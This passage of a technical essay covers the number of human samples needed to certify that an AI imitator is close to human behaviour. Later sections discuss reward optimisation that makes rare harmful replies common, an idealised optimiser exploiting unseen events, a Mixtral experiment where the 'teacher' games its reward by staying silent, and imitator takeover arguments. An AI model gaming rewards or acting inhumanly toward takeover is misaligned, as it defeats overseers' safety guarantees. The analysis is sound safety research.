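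The limit K = 20 applies to the model but not to people. In somebody's email, almost any word can be followed by almost any other, or by a surname, an order number or a typing error. These rare choices can't be ignored, because they add up in the same way as the mismatches between the two engines. Suppose people choose a token outside the model's 20 only 1% of the time at each step. Then 92% of their 250-token emails contain at least one token the model could not have produced there, so the distance is at least 0.92. To come within 0.1 of people, the model's list would have to include their choice about 99.96% of the time at every step.

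If any token in the vocabulary can come next, K equals V and the bound rises to 800 billion human answers, or about a million working years. A better algorithm might need far fewer, but when both sources are known only through samples, the proven minimum at this K is about 270 million.

Testing for exact equality takes far fewer queries than estimating a distance. *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing Using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) gives a test whose number of queries grows roughly in proportion to L and only logarithmically with vocabulary size, so length is no longer an obstacle when subcube queries are available. But the test is guaranteed to pass a model only if the model is a perfect copy.

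### Letting the tester choose the options

A prefix restricts a source to the texts that begin with it. Theorists also study a tester who may restrict the source to any set of outcomes and draw from that set in the original proportions. The difference between identity and closeness testing is sharper in this setting. When one distribution is known, the number of queries depends only on ε and not on n. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2014) proved in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* that closeness testing, which they call equivalence testing, needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as √(log log n). *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* gives a test that needs about log log n queries.

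The gap exists because a tester with the reference list can ask for a choice among outcomes that should be about equally likely. Without the list, she first has to find out how probable typical outcomes are. That probability could fall in any of about log n orders of magnitude, and a binary search over them takes about log log n steps.

In practice the growth is negligible. For n = 10^1277, log log n is about 8 and its square root about 3. In ordinary sampling both tasks require a number of samples that grows as a power of n, so the theorem establishes a difference in kind between them. A developer using the model as the known reference would have the easier task.

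It is hard to get people to answer such queries. We could ask them which of two replies they would have sent, but the theorem applies only if they choose between the two in the same proportions as people who write from scratch, and they may not. The theorem's query count also excludes the work of choosing the sets, which is infeasible for a list of 10^1277 texts unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

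### Testing whole texts against a model's probabilities

Most human text comes in finished pieces, and nobody can ask for other continuations. A developer might have only a set of human emails and a model whose probabilities she can compute. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) assume the same kind of access in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, but for a different purpose. Their tool, Anubis, takes a set of computer programs and decides whether most of them came from a particular language model.

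Anubis draws fresh samples from the model and sorts both sets into buckets of texts whose probabilities under the model differ by at most a factor of two. It compares how the two sets are spread over the buckets, then compares the sets within each bucket by summing ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y) over the texts, where X and Y count how often a text appears in each set. Anubis accepts only if both comparisons pass.

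Different strings of tokens can spell the same text, which makes the text's probability harder to compute. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has at least two ways to write "a!=b", and the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Anubis adds up only some of these, which gives a lower bound.

For the experiments, three small models each generated 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short Python problems. Canonne and colleagues mixed solutions from a target model with solutions from another in varying proportions. They used Anubis to distinguish sets with a low share of the target's solutions from sets with a high share. When the cutoffs for low and high were at least 70 percentage points apart, for example 20% and 90%, Anubis ranked a high-share set above a low-share one more than 90% of the time with about 2,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, they report at least 80%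 reliability.

These numbers are encouraging for tracing the origin of code, but we can learn little from them about certifying closeness, because the limits are shares of a mixture, not distances, and the test only had to detect the difference between particular models. The theorem behind an idealised version of Anubis does deal with distances, but it builds on *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* and needs about as many samples as that paper's tolerant test, a number that still grows with n. It also assumes that the model spreads its probability almost evenly.

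The dependence on n comes from the need for repeated samples. If no long email appears twice, every term of the sum is zero, so the comparison within buckets detects nothing. The test then only checks whether the model assigns people's emails about the same probability as its own. Suppose people used only a random half of the texts in each bucket, each twice as often as the model does. Their distance from the model would be 1/2, but each bucket's total probability would be the same, so the check would miss the difference. Short Python solutions repeat much more often than emails do, which may be why Anubis did so well with a few thousand of them.

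### Strings from simple machines

Another way to avoid the worst case is to assume that the reference has a simple structure. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) considers references that can be generated by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that emits one symbol at each step and moves between states according to fixed weights. Very long strings are exponentially unlikely under such a reference. The test therefore picks a length beyond which the reference has less than ε/3 of its probability, discards longer samples and runs a tolerant test on the rest.

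This assumption makes the set of possible strings finite, but not small. If k is the number of strings up to the chosen length, the test needs about √k/ε² + k/log k samples, and k grows exponentially with that length. For DNA strings of up to ten letters, drawn from an alphabet of four, k is at most about 4 million and the test needs roughly 500,000 samples at ε = 0.1. For 250 tokens from the Llama vocabulary, k is at least 10^1277, which is far too large for the assumption to help.

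Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, want to use such a test to certify that a language model behaves like an automaton, whose properties are easier to verify. They also describe how to convert a simplified, one-layer transformer into an automaton, though this requires tables that grow exponentially with text length. They have not tried the approach on a real language model.

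Their definition requires the tester to accept whenever the ℓ1 distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above the same ε. No finite number of samples can guarantee this, because one candidate may lie just below ε and another just above, and telling them apart takes more and more samples as they get closer to each other.

The algorithm calls a tolerant tester with thresholds ε/3 and ε, which guarantees nothing for distances between them. To cover this gap, the proof relies on the claim that if the total distance is below ε, and long strings account for at most 2ε/3 of it, then short strings must account for less than ε/3. That doesn't follow, since the long strings may contribute nothing. If a model is at distance 0.9ε and all of the difference is among short strings, the tester may reject it every time. At best, the algorithm is sure to accept below ε/3 and to reject above 5ε/3.

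The 2025 paper is inconsistent on the same point. Its definition and main theorem use a single threshold, but it describes the algorithm as accepting below ε and rejecting from 5ε/3 upwards. Neither figure is guaranteed. The tolerant tester inside the algorithm is again guaranteed to accept only up to ε/3. A developer relying on the definition in either the 2025 or the 2026 version would expect a model at distance 0.9ε to pass, but neither algorithm guarantees that. The 2025 algorithm also discards long samples without counting them, so it could pass a source that produces mostly long strings if its short strings occur in the same proportions as the reference's. The 2026 version guards against this by rejecting when more than a fraction ε/3 of the samples are too long.

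## What if people differ and each gives only one answer?

Every sample count so far assumes that the human replies are independent draws from one distribution, but human data seldom are. A survey collects one answer from each of many people, and an email archive holds one reply to each of many emails. Either arrangement can make the standard tests fail, and in the worst cases no test works.

### The average clerk

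The human distribution in the refund example is the average of the clerks' individual distributions, so a model can match it without resembling any of them. Suppose half the clerks always refuse late refunds and the other half always offer store credit. A model that chooses between these replies by tossing a fair coin for each email is at distance 0 from the average and at distance 1/2 from every clerk. If a customer writes twice to the same clerk, the clerk gives the same answer both times, whereas the model's two answers would differ half the time. The model's distribution over pairs of replies is therefore at distance 1/2 from the clerks' average distribution over pairs.

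A model that matches the average of all clerks also copies the worst clerk's behavior, at the rate it occurs in that average. If one clerk in a thousand leaks customer data in every reply, a perfect imitation of the average leaks it in one reply in a thousand, and this can happen to any customer. Certifying that a model is close to one chosen clerk would require all the samples to come from her, 100,000 of them for a million outcomes at ε = 0.1, so a developer normally has to use the average instead.

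One answer per person is enough if the developer picks people at random from a large population, because each answer is then a draw from the population's average distribution and the usual bounds apply. Problems arise when the group is fixed and each member answers only once, for instance when a developer compares a model with the same demonstrators who trained it, or recruits one clerk from each branch of a chain. Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, worked out how many samples testing needs in this case.

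### Eighteen clerks and thirty-six greetings

Suppose a model opens each email with one of 36 greetings, all equally likely, and a tester wants to know whether the average distribution of greetings across a shop's 18 clerks is also uniform. If each clerk chooses at random between two greetings that nobody else uses, the clerks together use all 36 equally often, and the model should pass. If each clerk instead always uses a single greeting of her own, half of the greetings never appear. The average is then at distance 1/2 from uniform, and the model should fail.

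If the tester collects one greeting from each clerk, she gets 18 different greetings in both cases. She doesn't know beforehand which clerk uses which greeting, so the list fits both cases equally well and she can only guess which one she is looking at.

This is a scaled-down version of the counterexample that Garg and colleagues use. The general version shows that no test can reliably tell a uniform average over n outcomes from one at distance 1/4 using single answers from n/2 people or fewer. With a million outcomes, even 500,000 people are too few, although the standard formula gives a requirement of only about 16,000 answers. Learning the average to within ε still takes on the order of n/ε² single answers, as it does with independent draws, so collecting one answer per person removes most of the reduction in sample size that testing offers over learning.

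A suspicious tester might notice the lack of repeats, since 18 independent draws from 36 greetings average 4.25 matching pairs and have none only about once in 180 tries. She could then conclude that the clerks differ, but she still wouldn't know their average, and some groups of clerks differ without showing even this sign. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (Aliakbarpour and Silwal, 2019) describes one such group. The first clerk always uses greeting 1. The second uses greeting 1 one time in 36 and otherwise greeting 2. The third uses greetings 1 and 2 one time in 36 each and otherwise greeting 3, and so on. None of the 18 uses greetings 19 to 36, so the average is again at distance 1/2 from uniform. Yet any two clerks match with probability exactly 1/36, and any three with probability 1/36², just like independent draws from the uniform distribution.

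### A second answer from each person

The repeat test depends on how often two draws from the average match. Each draw would take a greeting from a clerk picked at random, so one time in 18 both draws would come from the same clerk. When each clerk gives only one answer, the data contain no same-clerk pairs, and the groups differ in those pairs.

Garg and colleagues repair the test by asking everyone twice. The tester counts the clerks who give the same greeting both times. She then counts the pairs of clerks whose first greetings match, doubles that number and adds it to the first count. This total divided by 18² equals, on average, the sum of the squared probabilities of the average distribution. If that distribution is uniform, the total should be about 18²/36 = 9.

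| How each clerk chooses | Distance of the average from uniform | Repeats among single answers | Clerks who repeat themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 36 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Between two of her own | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Always one of her own | 0.5 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Staircase | 0.5 | 4.25 | 11 | 19.5 |

The counts are averages over many trials. The total is 9 for both groups that match the model and at least 18 for the two that don't. Counting only the clerks who repeat themselves would also separate these four groups, but it would miss another group in which everybody chooses evenly from the same 18 greetings. Typically only about one clerk in that group repeats herself, although the group is at distance 1/2 from uniform and its total is 18.

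Suppose the tester accepts any total up to 13. She passes the clerks who choose from all 36 about 86% of the time and those with two greetings each about 98% of the time. She always rejects the clerks with one greeting each, and she rejects the staircase more than 90% of the time.

She has to keep track of who gave each answer. If she pools all 36 answers and counts the repeats, the clerks who choose freely produce 17.5 on average and the clerks with one greeting each produce 18. Garg and colleagues prove that, for large n, pooling itself causes this problem. They construct two groups, one whose average is uniform and one whose average is about 0.04 away from uniform. The pooled answers from the two groups look almost alike, even when the number of answers is proportional to n.

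With two answers per person and the names kept, the number of people needed is on the order of

√n/ε² + 1/ε⁴,

for the uniform distribution or any other known reference. For a million outcomes at ε = 0.1, that is 110,000 people instead of the 100,000 draws an ordinary identity test needs. At ε = 0.01, it is 110 million instead of 10 million. Nobody knows whether the extra term is necessary. It appears because the usual proof relies on a quantity that keeps the chance variation down, and this quantity can vanish when people's habits don't overlap. The proof's constants also run to 2,600, so it promises nothing about 18 clerks. The small case works because the distance there is so large.

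An auditor who can't read the model's probabilities needs the closeness version. Garg and colleagues prove that three answers per person are enough, with on the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) people, although they strongly believe that two answers would do. In the running example this is 4.6 million people, compared with 215,000 independent draws. The steep dependence on ε comes from an older method of analysis and may not reflect how many people the test really needs.

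The tester might avoid this problem by first showing that the clerks are alike, but that takes far more greetings than asking each clerk for a second one. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that testing whether m distributions over n outcomes are all equal takes on the order of n^(2/3)m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + √(nm)/ε² samples, spread at random over the m sources. For 18 clerks, 36 possible greetings and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 3,200 greetings, or more than 170 from each clerk.

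Aliakbarpour and Silwal's test works with one answer from each person, but it relies on stronger assumptions. It decides whether all the sources match the reference or all of them are far from it, and it needs only √n/ε² people if everyone differs from the reference in the same direction on each outcome. That could happen when a company policy makes every clerk more generous than the model, but not with personal habits, because a clerk uses her favourite greeting more than the model does while her colleagues use it less.

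### Errors that cancel across prompts

Comparing archives of finished emails can hide similar differences if the replies are pooled across prompts. Suppose half of a shop's customers are returning damaged goods and the other half have changed their minds. Clerks refund only the customers with damaged goods, while the model refunds only those who changed their minds. Both refund 50% of customers, so the distance between the pooled replies is 0, even though the distance is 1 for each email.

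The remedy is to compare the two sides' distributions of prompt-reply pairs. If both sides answer prompts from the same list, in the same proportions, the total variation distance between these distributions equals the average of the distances on the individual prompts. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) extends this comparison to sides that received different prompts by reweighting the data, which works only as well as the weights can be estimated.

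Every possible pair of a prompt and a reply now counts as an outcome. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 possible replies to each, there are a million pairs. An identity test on these pairs at ε = 0.1 takes 100,000 human replies, or 100 per prompt, while testing each prompt separately at the same ε would take about 3.2 million. But the test on pairs controls only the average distance across prompts, and a model with an average distance of 0.1 can be completely wrong on a tenth of them.

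The number of human replies needed also grows with the number of prompts, and customers hardly ever send the same email twice. Suppose people agree about every email, so that all of them would grant the refund or all would refuse it, but nobody can predict which from the wording. The model grants each refund at random with probability 1/2, so it is at distance 1/2 from people on every email. With one human reply per email, the human replies look random too, and even a million emails and complete knowledge of the model wouldn't reveal the difference. Two human replies to each of 20 emails would, because each pair would match, and random replies would match on all 20 only about once in a million tries.

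Shah and Peters proved a general result of this kind in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), and Lee and colleagues extended it to comparisons between two sources. If we treat prompts as the background variable, their theorem applies when prompts vary continuously and so never repeat. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the two sources are like, then also detects any real difference at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts this with the case where the background variable's values repeat and testing is possible.

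These theorems cover cases where the two sides receive different prompts in unknown proportions. A developer can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether a person or the model answers each email. Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable when one of the conditional distributions is known, and the coin toss tells the developer the chance that a person answered a given email. A test can then detect some differences, such as a higher overall refund rate, but it still could not detect that people agree on every email.

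Otherwise the tester has to assume that similar prompts get similar answers. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews methods that rely on this kind of assumption. A tester could group similar emails and compare replies within each group. This seems risky for a safety certificate, because a single word in an email can change what a person would do.

### Choosing the prompts

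When prompts do repeat by chance, testing is possible but expensive. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, solved a problem that covers yes-or-no replies from two sources to M different prompts, where the two sides may receive the prompts in different proportions. The number of samples needed is on the order of

max(√M/ε², min(M^(7/8)/ε, M^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))).

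At ε = 0.1, this gives about 4,200 replies for 1,000 prompts and 1.8 million for a million prompts. The test can use only the prompts that happen to get at least four replies.

A tester who can choose the prompts doesn't have to wait for the same one to come up twice by chance. In *Testing Properties of Collections of Distributions*, Levi, Ron and Rubinfeld (2013) compare a tester who chooses which distribution to sample each time with one who receives samples from randomly chosen distributions. To check whether many distributions have similar means, the first can pick about 1/ε of them at random and sample each repeatedly, no matter how many distributions there are. The second needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distributions.

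The same approach works for comparing people with a model. If the average distance over prompts is at least 0.1, then at least 5% of prompts have a distance of 0.05 or more. A random selection of 59 prompts includes at least one of these with 95% probability. If replies are yes or no and the model's probabilities are known, testing a prompt at distance 0.05 takes about 570 human replies. The whole study therefore needs about 33,000, plus extra replies to avoid a false alarm across the 59 tests. The total doesn't depend on how many different emails customers might send.

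### Asking people again

For a large population, the best design is therefore to pick a modest number of prompts at random and send each to many randomly chosen people. Nobody has to answer the same prompt twice. If the group is fixed, the developer can draw a clerk at random, with replacement, for each copy of a prompt, so that some clerks answer several times and others not at all. The standard tests then apply without any record of who wrote what. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this in which the number of answers per person follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one answer each, about 26% of people answer more than once.

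In a fixed group, both this design and the two-answer test need each person's repeated answers to be independent draws, and memory can prevent that. Suppose the clerks with two greetings each copy their earlier answer half the time. The group's average is still uniform, but 13.5 clerks now repeat themselves on average instead of 9, and a tester with a cut-off at 13 rejects the group about half the time. The opposite habit is more dangerous. If clerks with one favourite greeting feel that a second request calls for something new, half of them might switch. The number who repeat themselves would then fall from 18 to about 9, and the tester would usually pass a model that she should reject.

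Waiting longer between requests weakens people's memory of the first one but gives them time to change. A clerk who has read a new refund policy in the meantime no longer answers from the same distribution. Changing the customer name and some of the wording makes the clerk less likely to recognize the repeat, but the developer then has to assume that the two emails are equivalent.

Random prompts will also usually miss rare situations. If a model goes wrong on one email in 10,000, a random selection of 59 emails will miss the problem more than 99% of the time. A developer worried about particular situations has to choose prompts that cover them, and the result then applies only to those prompts.

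## How close must an imitator be for safety, and how many human samples would that take?

The argument that a close imitator is safe assumes that a person in the imitator's place would cause a given harm with at most some tiny probability p, and that the imitator is within total variation distance ε of people. The imitator would then cause the harm with probability at most p + ε.

The argument is valid, but it is reassuring only if ε is very small. A distance of 0.01 would be an impressive result for a trained model, but it still allows the model to cause the harm once in a hundred uses, even if no person ever would. A shop would not accept that risk from a clerk answering email if the harm were deleting the customer database.

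The first premise needs support too, and counting human samples provides little. If clerks cause no harm in 30,000 emails, we can be 95% confident only that p is below one in 10,000 (3 divided by 30,000). For an act like deleting the database, the premise rests on what we know about people in general.

### From one use to many

A developer can also start from the harm she would tolerate and work out the ε she needs. Over T separate uses, the expected number of harms is at most T(p + ε). If p is negligible, the chance of at least one harm can be as high as about Tε when Tε is small. At ε = 0.01, this chance can reach 63% after a hundred uses.

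The developer needs ε below 1/T to expect less than one harm in T uses. An identity test takes √n/ε² human samples, so the number needed grows with T². A service used ten times as often needs a hundred times as many human samples to guarantee the same limit on expected accidents.

According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Allowing one harm a day at that volume requires an ε of 4 × 10^-10. With a million possible replies, the identity test would take about 6 × 10^21 human replies.

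Mistakes can add up faster when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model performs a task of T = 100 steps and errs with probability ε = 1/10,000 at each step, as long as it is in a situation that people would have reached. The chance that it leaves such situations is at most Tε, or 1%. Once it has left them, its training no longer applies, and it may err at every remaining step. The average number of mistakes is therefore at most T²ε, which is 1 here. Cohen and colleagues, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, credit this bound to Ross and Bagnell, who also found a training method that lowers it to Tε when the model can recover from its errors.

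### Keeping rare events rare

A ratio bound would suit safety better. It limits the imitator's probability of any event to C times the human probability, so the imitator almost never does what people almost never do. If C is 2 and people cause a harm once in a trillion messages, a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day would cause the harm at most about once every 200 days on average.

Samples can't establish a ratio bound for events they don't contain. To check that the imitator does something at most twice as often as people, a tester must estimate how often people do it, which takes on the order of a trillion human samples for a one-in-a-trillion event. With fewer, the tester can't distinguish a human probability of one in a trillion from zero. If the human probability is zero, the imitator violates any ratio bound, because an ordinary language model gives every possible token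 at least a tiny probability.

A developer can show that the harm is rare by testing the model alone, but that test doesn't measure how closely the model resembles people.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the model's outputs, is a compromise. If the divergence is 0.01 (in natural logarithms) and people commit an act once in a billion times, the model commits it at most about once in 1,260 times. That is better than once in a hundred, but still nearly 800,000 times the human rate. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the human one, so a huge ratio on a small share of outputs adds little to it. Samples alone can't bound this divergence either.

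### One harmful reply in ten thousand

Suppose a model matches the clerks perfectly, except that it sends a harmful reply in one email out of 10,000. Its distance from them is 0.0001. How hard the flaw is to find depends on what the harmful replies look like.

If anyone would recognise the harm on sight, the tester needs no human data and can simply read the model's replies. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, reading about 30,000 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful reply. In general, she needs on the order of 1/ε replies, where ε is the fraction that are harmful.

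Even a harm that nobody would recognise can be detected by repetition if it always takes the same form. In 100,000 of the model's replies, the harmful one would appear about ten times. If the ordinary replies are drawn from a million equally likely ones, probably none of them would appear more than four times. Comparing the model's replies with 100,000 from human clerks would then show that the clerks don't favour the harmful reply.

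Detecting a harm takes many samples when the harmful replies look ordinary. Suppose half of the million replies are on a secret list, and a thief reads any of them as a sign that the customer is away from home. Clerks send listed replies half the time, by coincidence. In one email out of 10,000, the model replaces an unlisted reply with a listed one. Every listed reply then becomes 0.02% more common than it is among clerks, and each looks exactly like something a clerk would write.

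A tester who had the list could count how often clerks and the model use it. Telling 50.01% from 50% takes on the order of 1/ε² human replies, or 100 million. Without the list, she has to test the whole distribution, which takes √n/ε², or 100 billion.

### The budget

The table gives the number of human samples needed for a million possible outcomes, with constant factors dropped. The tolerant test uses the model's known probabilities, passes any model within ε/2 of people, and fails any model at a distance of ε or more. The working time assumes that one person writes one reply a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

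| ε | Identity testing | Closeness testing | Tolerant testing | Working years, identity | Working years, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 1.9 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 10 million | 190 million | 83 | 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 trillion | 830,000 | 16 million |

A large company could afford the human samples needed in the first row and perhaps those for the exact tests in the second. In the last row, even the tests guaranteed to pass only a perfect copy need about 10^11 human samples.

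Diakonikolas and Kane proved a bound under which extra model replies lower only the first closeness figure. Reducing the number of possible replies doesn't help enough, because an identity test at ε = 0.0001 with only four possible replies still takes about 200 million human replies, or about 1,700 working years.

Reducing the error probability from one in three to one in a million raises the requirement from 100 billion samples to about 370 billion for identity testing and, by the formula of Diakonikolas and colleagues, about 380 billion for closeness testing.

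### What existing records of human choices could certify

Psychologists have already assembled large datasets of human decisions for training and testing models. *Centaur* (2024) is a language model fine-tuned on one of these, Psych-101, to predict how people behave in experiments. Psych-101 has 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-101's successor, Psych-201, which has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. SocSci210, from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), has more people (400,491) but fewer responses (2.9 million).

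The newest large collection is smaller and partly artificial. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and evaluated their model Chiron on 1,411,750 decisions. Of these, 307,904 belong to virtual respondents, which they created to match the averages and spreads in published studies because individual answers are rarely public. That may be a sensible way to train, but invented respondents can't serve as evidence about people when certifying a model.

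Games provide far more data. Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* contains about 7.14 billion chess games.

Suppose, very generously, that every response in a dataset were an independent draw from one distribution over a million outcomes. The smallest distances that the data could then certify are roughly these, counting each chess game as one response:

| Dataset | Human responses | Smallest ε, exact test | Smallest ε, tolerant test |
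|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess games | 7.14 billion | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Psych-201 | 25.9 million | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Psych-101 | 10.7 million | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| SocSci210 | 2.9 million | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chiron, without virtual respondents | 1.1 million | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Even on this assumption, a model that passed the exact test on Psych-201 could cause a harm in about one use out of 160.

The real figures are worse, because the responses are spread across many different questions. SocSci210 has 5,998 distinct combinations of question and experimental condition, with about 480 answers each on average. If a question offers five options, 480 answers are enough to certify an ε of about 0.07. In Psych-101, an experiment has about 67,000 choices on average, but a participant's choice often depends on what happened in earlier rounds, and few other participants will have had exactly the same history.

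Every chess game starts from the same position, which allows 20 first moves, so the Lichess data contains billions of human answers to a single question. If the games were independent, that would be enough to certify that an imitator's distribution of first moves is within about 0.000025, or one in 40,000, of the human distribution. After the first move the games branch out, and most later positions occur in only a few of them.

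Binz and colleagues score language models on Psych-201 by the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what each person did. The best model scored 1.557. This score is the sum of how unpredictable people are and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from them, so it isn't a distance between the two. A perfect copy of erratic people could get the same score as a poor copy of steady ones. The score still ranks models well, because people's unpredictability adds the same amount to every model's score.

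### A proof about the learning method

A developer who can't measure such small distances might instead prove something about how the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues do this for their imitator, which queries the human demonstrator when it is uncertain.

The imitator starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about the demonstrator and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches. At each step, it considers a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all likelier ones. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses under consideration assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

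Suppose the group has two hypotheses about a refund request. The clerk grants it with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.8 under the first, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 under the second. The imitator then grants it with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.7 and asks the clerk with the remaining 0.1. If the first hypothesis is true, the customer gets a refund with probability 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, which is 10% higher than the clerk's own 0.2.

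As long as the true description is in the leading group, the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's, for any action, is at most 1 plus the chance of asking, and so at most 2. But these bounds multiply at each step, so a long run needs a different argument.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about long runs. The imitator asks less and less often, in the sense that the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. And if an event would have probability p over t steps with the human acting throughout, its probability with the imitator is at most roughly

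t²s / (ln(t²s/27p))³, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Here A is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true description. The full formula subtracts a small correction inside the cube, which raises the limit a little. This limit goes to zero as p does, unlike p + ε.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the demonstrator is on the initial list.
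- Neither the demonstrator nor the surroundings react to whether the imitator or the human chose an action.
- The designer sets α well below w, which she has to guess.

The limit also applies only to runs in which the true description stays in the leading group throughout. The other runs have total probability at most α/w, and the theorem doesn't limit the harm in them. A smaller α makes them rarer, but it also raises s and makes the imitator query the human more often.

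The logarithm makes the limit extremely weak in practice. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the limit falls below 1 only if the event's probability under human behavior is below about 10^-34,600. For a run this short, multiplying the factors of 2 gives a better threshold, about 10^-301, but it is also too small to be useful.

In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the method works much better than its guarantee. An imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps, 32,768.

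The theorem applies to systems that follow this algorithm, which an ordinary language model doesn't, so better constants wouldn't make it a measurement of a trained network. An ordinary model has one set of learned weights, with no list of rival descriptions, no value for w or α, and no rule for returning the decision to a person when the descriptions disagree. In their 2024 paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently enough for practical use. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards this, but are reluctant to endorse that approach where a catastrophe is possible.

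### Optimising an imitator

After training a model to imitate people, developers usually train it further to earn a high reward, which can make a rare flaw common.

Suppose the model with one harmful reply in 10,000 drafts 1,000 replies to each email, and customers receive the one that a scoring program rates highest. If a flaw makes the program rate harmful replies above all others, customers will receive a harmful reply to 9.5% of emails.

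The 2024 paper studies a common safeguard against this, a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the imitator. The limit would work well with a perfect imitator, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealised Bayesian imitator is a poor substitute for the people it learned from. If a simple event has never happened, the hypothesis "this person acts as usual until the event, and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward" fits the data exactly as well as "this person acts as usual". Its description is only slightly longer, and each extra bit halves its weight, so it keeps a meaningful share of the imitator's weight. An optimiser can therefore wait for the event and then act as the first hypothesis predicts. The divergence, in bits, is at most about the extra length of the description, however long the optimised behaviour lasts and however safe the demonstrator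 was.

More human data doesn't raise that limit for a given event. It only forces the optimiser to find an event that still hasn't happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that the simplest such event gets more complex extraordinarily slowly as the data grows.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the model played a teacher and earned reward when another program judged a student's replies to be positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a divergence limit of 20, in natural logarithms, the teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. With a limit of 10, it did so part of the time. A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to picking out behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves this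 way. GPT-3.5 rated the original model above the two optimised versions in 89% and 85% of comparisons. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is a simple behaviour and the model didn't arrive at it by reasoning about its reward.

Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the optimiser raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the imitator is perfect. If those actions are harmful, they receive all the extra probability that ε allows, so it is unsafe to treat ε as a margin for random errors.

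A certificate for an imitator doesn't carry over once the model is trained further. Binz and colleagues found that models trained further as assistants, reasoners or image readers predicted people less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Further training can also improve prediction. *Centaur*, which was trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training data.

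### Is imitation safe without a certificate?

Cohen and Hutter argue that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and that an indistinguishable imitator would be safe. They say anyone who predicts a catastrophe should therefore explain carefully how training would fail to produce such an imitator. Their argument doesn't rely on a measured distance between the imitator and humans.

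An imitator that stayed close to people after every possible history would be very unlikely to take over. A takeover would presumably need many acts that no person would commit. If the imitator were always within 0.01 of people, the probability of five such acts in a row would be at most 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But tests and training data cover only the histories that people have produced. The first inhuman act would put the imitator outside those histories, and the second could then be almost certain. The debate is therefore mainly about whether an imitator might contain something that coordinates its errors.

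Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggests that imitating people might be unsafe. People plan, so a good imitator has to learn some version of their planning, and it probably won't learn exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned in the fully optimal way that would lead to a takeover, and that a capable imitator should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning.

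This reply is strong if the two kinds of planning lead to different choices in the training data, but weaker if they differ only in situations the data lacks, where human samples don't help either. Krueger himself is very uncertain how much the problem matters, and notes that an approximation may be good enough or that mistakes may be relatively harmless.

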